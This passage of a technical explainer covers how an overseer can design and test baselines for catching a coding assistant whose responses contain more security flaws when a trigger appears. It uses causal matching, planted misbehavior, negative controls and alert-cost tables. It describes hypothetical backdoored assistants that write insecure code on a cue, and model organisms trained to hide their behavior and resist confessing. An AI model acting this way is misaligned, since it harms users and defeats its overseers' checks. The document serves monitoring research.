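The calculation cancels out model B's usual number of flaws, which avoids the problem of large differences between models in *CIPHER*. It also removes any change the trigger words cause for legitimate reasons. In CrowdStrike's prompts, for example, mentioning an industrial control system could lead any model to write more complicated code. But if the trigger adds three flaws in model A and two in model B, the result is only one flaw, and if it adds the same number to both, the result is zero.

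The second model also adds noise. With n responses for each of the four averages and the same σ in both models, the variance of the estimate is 4σ²/n, twice the variance from comparing only model A with and without the cue. If the cue has no legitimate effect on the code, the overseer would learn more by drawing all the responses from model A.

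## How can an overseer find out whether a baseline is overmatched?

An overmatched baseline is hard to recognize from its results, because a comparison that has lost the sign of misbehavior looks just like a comparison with a normal response. The overseer therefore has to test the baseline itself, first by reasoning about each feature and then by experiment:

1. Name the suspected cause and the moment it starts to act.
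2. Draw the causal diagram and place every candidate feature in it.
3. Drop features that the suspected cause could change, and features that do little except predict it.
4. Plant known misbehavior and measure how much of it each remaining feature hides.
5. Run comparisons that should show no difference.
6. Compare the results of loose and tight matching on real requests.

### Sorting features by time

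For the coding assistant, the suspected cause is a mention of the region, which takes effect when the assistant reads the request. A hidden aim would take effect during training, so even the model's responses from last month would come after it. The overseer then checks whether each feature existed before the response began and whether the suspected cause could have changed it.

| Feature | Did it exist before the response? | Should the overseer match on it? |
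|---|---|---|
| Programming language the customer asked for | Yes | Yes, because it affects the number of flaws |
| Flaws in the customer's files before the first request | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's country | Yes | Only if it affects the flaws in some way other than through the mention of the region |
| Code the assistant wrote earlier in the conversation | Yes | No, if the region had already come up |
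| Length of the response | No | No |
| Software library | No, unless the customer specified it | Only if the customer specified it |

Researchers rarely write down this sorting. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* (van Zwieten, Dai and colleagues, 2023) examined 84 reviews of how income, education or occupation affects health. Only 5% of the reviews clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators, and 2% drew a causal diagram. When judging study quality, 54% considered confounding but only 2% considered overadjustment. Van Zwieten and colleagues acknowledge that some reviews may have made the distinction without reporting it, but others wrongly called mediators confounders or recommended adjusting for mediators.

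Smit and colleagues cite a review of studies with several risk factors, about seven in ten of which adjusted each factor for all the others. An overseer who matches on every feature in the logs would make the same mistake.

### The rule in online experiments

Technology companies follow a strict version of the timing rule when they test changes to their products. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares an outcome such as purchases. Users differ so much that a small effect is hard to detect. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method called CUPED, which subtracts the part of the outcome that is predictable from data collected before the experiment. On Microsoft's search engine Bing, CUPED reduced variance by about 50%, so a test needed only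 about half as many users.

Let Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ be the average outcomes with the new and the old version, and let X̄₁ and X̄₀ be the two groups' averages on some earlier measurement, such as last month's purchases. The adjusted estimate is

(Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − θ(X̄₁ − X̄₀), where θ = cov(X, Y) / var(X)

With random assignment, the two groups' earlier averages differ only by chance, so the second term removes noise without biasing the result. If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², so a 50% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.7.

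The formula also shows that if the treatment shifts X by d, the estimate is wrong by θd. In the earlier example of skipped review steps, θ is 1 and d is 2, so the adjustment would remove two of the trigger's three flaws. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the treatment doesn't affect X, which is always true of data from before the experiment.

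CUPED is closely related to partial pooling. When X is the score of one reference case, τ = 3 and σ = 1, CUPED's θ is 0.9, the same weight that partial pooling gives that case. A poor choice of θ can make the estimate less precise even when X is valid. At ByteDance, Zhang and colleagues found that a common way of estimating one θ for both groups more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments.

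Some measurements taken during an experiment also meet the condition. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) argues that common changes to a shopping site's interface don't affect how many products people view or put in their carts, although both predict purchases. A more prominent cart button, however, could easily affect how many products people put in their carts. An overseer could similarly adjust for an outage at an outside service that disrupted the testing of the code, because a trigger in the request can't cause such an outage. But an overseer who doesn't know how a trigger works has little basis for assuming that it leaves any part of the response unaffected.

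### Early features that still mislead

Choosing features from before the suspected cause began to act ensures that the cause didn't change them, but it doesn't guarantee a good baseline.

An early feature may determine the suspected cause, as date of entry largely determined radiation dose at British Nuclear Fuels. Matching on such a feature wastes information and can magnify an existing bias. Suppose the customer's country explains three quarters of the variation in whether requests mention the region, and has no other connection with flaws. Vague requests mention the region more often and lead to more flaws, but the overseer hasn't measured vagueness. Matching on country removes three quarters of the variation in mentions, but none of the part that comes from vagueness. In a linear model, this makes the bias four times as large, so an error of 0.2 flaws becomes 0.8.

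Matching on early features can also select reference cases that contain the trigger, and the diagram may be wrong. The overseer therefore needs experiments too.

### Planting known misbehavior

The overseer can insert a trigger of known effect into randomly chosen requests and see whether the baseline detects it. Random insertion rules out confounding, so if matching on another feature changes the average gap between triggered responses and their reference cases, the trigger probably affects that feature. The other main possibility is that the overseer discarded requests without a match, and the trigger has a different effect on the requests that remain.

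A low detection rate doesn't by itself show that a baseline is overmatched, because the rate also falls when tight matching leaves fewer reference cases. The table is based on a hypothetical trigger that adds three flaws, two of them through skipped review steps. Skipped steps and page layout each account for half of σ², and the trigger doesn't affect page layout.

| Extra matching feature | Reference cases left | Average gap with the trigger | Standard deviation of the gap without it | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
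|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 1.12 | 64% |
| An irrelevant feature that few responses share | 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 42% |
| Page layout | 4 | 3 | 0.79 | 93% |
| Skipped review steps | 4 | 1 | 0.79 | 14% |

Detection falls in the second row because the comparison is noisier, and more reference cases would restore it. In the last row, it falls because the gap itself has shrunk, which indicates overmatching. Measuring the gap also takes fewer planted cases than measuring the change in detection rate. About 20 are enough to estimate the average gap with a standard error of 0.25 flaws, whereas confirming that the detection rate has fallen from 64% to 54% takes several hundred.

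An overseer who plants misbehavior to test a baseline has to make the model itself misbehave, not edit its scores afterwards. Epidemiologists often create a "synthetic positive control" by altering the data, because real treatments with an effect of known size are hard to find, as Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) explain in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*. For example, *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* starts with 160 outcomes that the treatments shouldn't affect, and shifts the estimate for each to imitate effects of 1.5, 2 and 4. This can test an adjustment for confounding. But if an overseer added three flaws to finished scores, the number of skipped steps wouldn't change. Matching on skipped steps would then seem to raise detection from 64% to 93%, whereas with a real trigger it would lower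 detection to 14%.

If random insertion plants the trigger only in the test requests, the reference cases from the logs won't contain it, and the test can't show what happens when reference cases share the suspected cause. A second test should also plant the trigger in the requests that supply reference cases, as often as the suspected cue appears there (40% of hard requests in the earlier example).

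### Planted and real misbehavior

A baseline that finds planted misbehavior may still miss real misbehavior. Researchers study hidden behavior using model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave on purpose. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator examined 56 of these models with one additional tool at a time, the same design as adding one matching feature at a time. The investigator identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% when it also had the best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

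The gain depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behavior. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that learned the behavior from documents describing it. For models that learned it from example conversations, the gain was modest and largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing.

Some methods might plant a stronger behavior than others, so *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. The researchers trained models to show harmless quirks, such as favoring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed a given quirk about equally often. The success of tools that read the models' internal states still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real fault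 might arise.

Planting a behavior can leave unnaturally clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic shifts a model's internal state even on unrelated text, enough for an AI investigator to work out the topic. The researchers tested 33 model organisms and think realistic training would leave weaker traces.

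But planting can also make detection harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that gave false cake-baking advice equally often, although one had begun to repeat itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, a tool that translates internal states into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. So an overseer can't treat results on planted cases as an upper or lower limit for real ones.

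These studies mostly tested tools that read internal states, and counts of security flaws may be less sensitive to the method of planting. Still, an overseer should plant the trigger in several ways and give most weight to the worst result. Wang and colleagues suggest two useful precautions. The first is to measure the behavior without the trigger as well as with it, since a model that has learned to write insecure code everywhere can't supply clean reference cases. The second is to blend the altered model with the original by averaging their weights (the numbers that training adjusts):

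blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

At q = 0 the model is unchanged, and at q = 1 the planted behavior is at its strongest. Intermediate values usually give a weaker behavior and do less damage to the model's other abilities. They also let the overseer find how weak a planted behavior can be before the baseline misses it.

Giving the assistant a quirk through a secret instruction is easier than training it in, but the quirk may also appear in responses to unrelated prompts. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, it appeared in up to 12.5% of such responses from models with secret instructions, compared with an average of 0.14% for trained models.

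### Comparisons that should show nothing

Epidemiologists check for bias with negative controls, which are tests for an effect that cannot exist. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* compares depression treatments and uses ingrown nails as one negative control. No antidepressant causes ingrown nails, but doctors may prescribe some antidepressants mainly to older people, who get ingrown nails more often. Those drugs could then appear to cause ingrown nails, but the apparent effect should vanish if the adjustment for age works.

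For the coding assistant, a good negative control is the number of flaws in the customer's files before the first request. The trigger can't have caused them, but difficult projects probably have more of them. If the files for requests that mention the region start with more flaws than the files for their matched counterparts, the matching hasn't made the projects comparable.

Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set two conditions for a test of this kind. The suspected cause must not affect the control outcome, and the biases that distort the main comparison must also distort the control. They cite a review of 184 papers, only 4.3% of which explained why the second condition should hold. They also advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result, because a small test may find nothing for lack of data.

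The overseer can check the false-alarm rate by treating ordinary responses as if they were suspicious and comparing them with their reference cases. With a target of 1%, 10,000 comparisons should give about 100 flags, and a result between 80 and 120 is consistent with chance. The overseer should also count flags separately for easy and hard tasks, because an average of 1% can hide a much higher rate for one kind of task.

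A negative control can't show that a baseline detects anything. Bots and colleagues warn that negative controls are sometimes poor at revealing bias toward zero, and that positive controls may work better for this. Overmatching often causes this kind of bias. For example, a baseline matched on a perfectly accurate account of a response's flaws would pass every negative control but never catch a bad response.

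### Loose and tight matching

The planted cases and null tests help the overseer interpret disagreements on real requests. Suppose responses that mention the region have three more flaws than others under loose matching, but only one more when the overseer also matches on some feature. The feature could be a confounder that inflated the difference under loose matching, or a mediator through which the trigger has most of its effect. The overseer can't tell which from the real requests, but can from the planted ones. If the difference for randomly planted triggers stays at three when the overseer matches on the feature, the feature is probably a confounder and matching on it is better. If that difference also falls to one, the feature is probably a mediator and the overseer should stop matching on it.

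Tight matching can also increase the gap. Easy tasks may have been masking the trigger's effect, and matching then corrects the comparison. Or matching may be exaggerating the harm because the trigger lowers the flaw count through the matched feature. The planted gap would grow only in the second case. These interpretations are most reliable when the real trigger works in roughly the same way as the planted one.

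A disagreement over one response is much weaker evidence. Suppose the loosest standard is the population norm and a tight one is a single reference case, with τ = 3 and σ = 1. In a million normal requests, each standard wrongly flags about 10,000 responses, but fewer than 400 responses are flagged by both. Most disagreements therefore reflect chance or the difficulty of the task, so the overseer should look for a pattern across many requests before changing the baseline. If a particular response matters, the overseer can remove one matching feature at a time to see which one made its flag disappear. A response may be anomalous even when both standards classify it as normal, because both sets of reference cases may contain the trigger.

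### Cost and base rates

Suppose the assistant answers a million requests, of which 100 are bad, with τ = 3, σ = 1 and Δ = 3. At a 1% false-alarm rate, any baseline wrongly flags about 10,000 responses. The norm catches about 8 of the bad ones, a baseline with one reference case catches 42, and a baseline with four catches 64. About one flag in 157 is correct with four reference cases, compared with one in 1,250 with the norm. If a person needs five minutes to review each flag, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours with any of these baselines.

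The overseer can save work by raising the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there are only about 100 false alarms. Four reference cases catch about 15 of the bad responses, while the norm usually catches none.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests how many alerts people can review. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one per 10,000 sessions. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this doesn't show how many cases both missed.

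Reference cases also take computing time. With one per request, the company has to generate twice as many responses, and with four, five times as many. It can reduce this by screening all responses against the population norm and creating reference cases only for the suspicious ones. The table compares such plans, each with its final threshold set to give about 10,000 false alarms.

| Plan | Extra responses | Bad requests that reach the matched check | Bad requests caught |
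|---|---|---|---|
| Population norm only | 0 | none | 8 |
| One reference case for every request | 1,000,000 | 100 | 42 |
| Four reference cases for every request | 4,000,000 | 100 | 64 |
| Screen that passes 10% of normal requests, then four reference cases | 400,000 | 37 | 33 |
| Screen that passes 40% of normal requests, then one reference case | 400,000 | 76 | 40 |

The stricter screen discards 63 of the 100 bad requests, mostly bad responses to easy tasks, and no later comparison can recover them. The looser screen uses the same number of extra responses and catches more, even though each request gets only one reference case. It catches nearly as many as giving every request a reference case would, with 60% fewer extra responses. The overseer should also send a small random sample of the rejected responses to the matched check, to learn what the screen is missing.

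### Choosing a baseline

The best choice depends on how much tasks vary, whether the overseer suspects a particular cue, and whether the assistant can run the request again.

| Situation | Suitable baseline | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Requests are much alike, and repeated responses vary widely | The population norm, pooled with any reference cases | A few noisy reference cases add more error than they remove |
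| Tasks differ widely, and the overseer suspects a cue | The same request without the cue, compared with placebo edits | The task's difficulty cancels out and the cue's effect remains |
| The assistant usually behaves well but occasionally fails | Reruns of the same request | Most reruns will be free of the failure |
| The assistant misbehaves steadily, and the cue is unknown | A separate model or examples that the overseer trusts | Reruns and similar requests would probably share the cause |
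| The overseer can't rerun the request | A prediction from features that existed before the response | The prediction allows for difficulty without using anything the trigger changed |
| The trigger may change how the assistant works | Reference cases not matched on effort or length, with effort scored separately | Careless work remains visible as evidence |
| There are too many requests to rerun | A loose population screen, then one reference case | Most of the detection remains at a fraction of the cost |
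| The effect is too small to see in one response | The average gap over many matched pairs | Random error shrinks as pairs accumulate, though bias doesn't |
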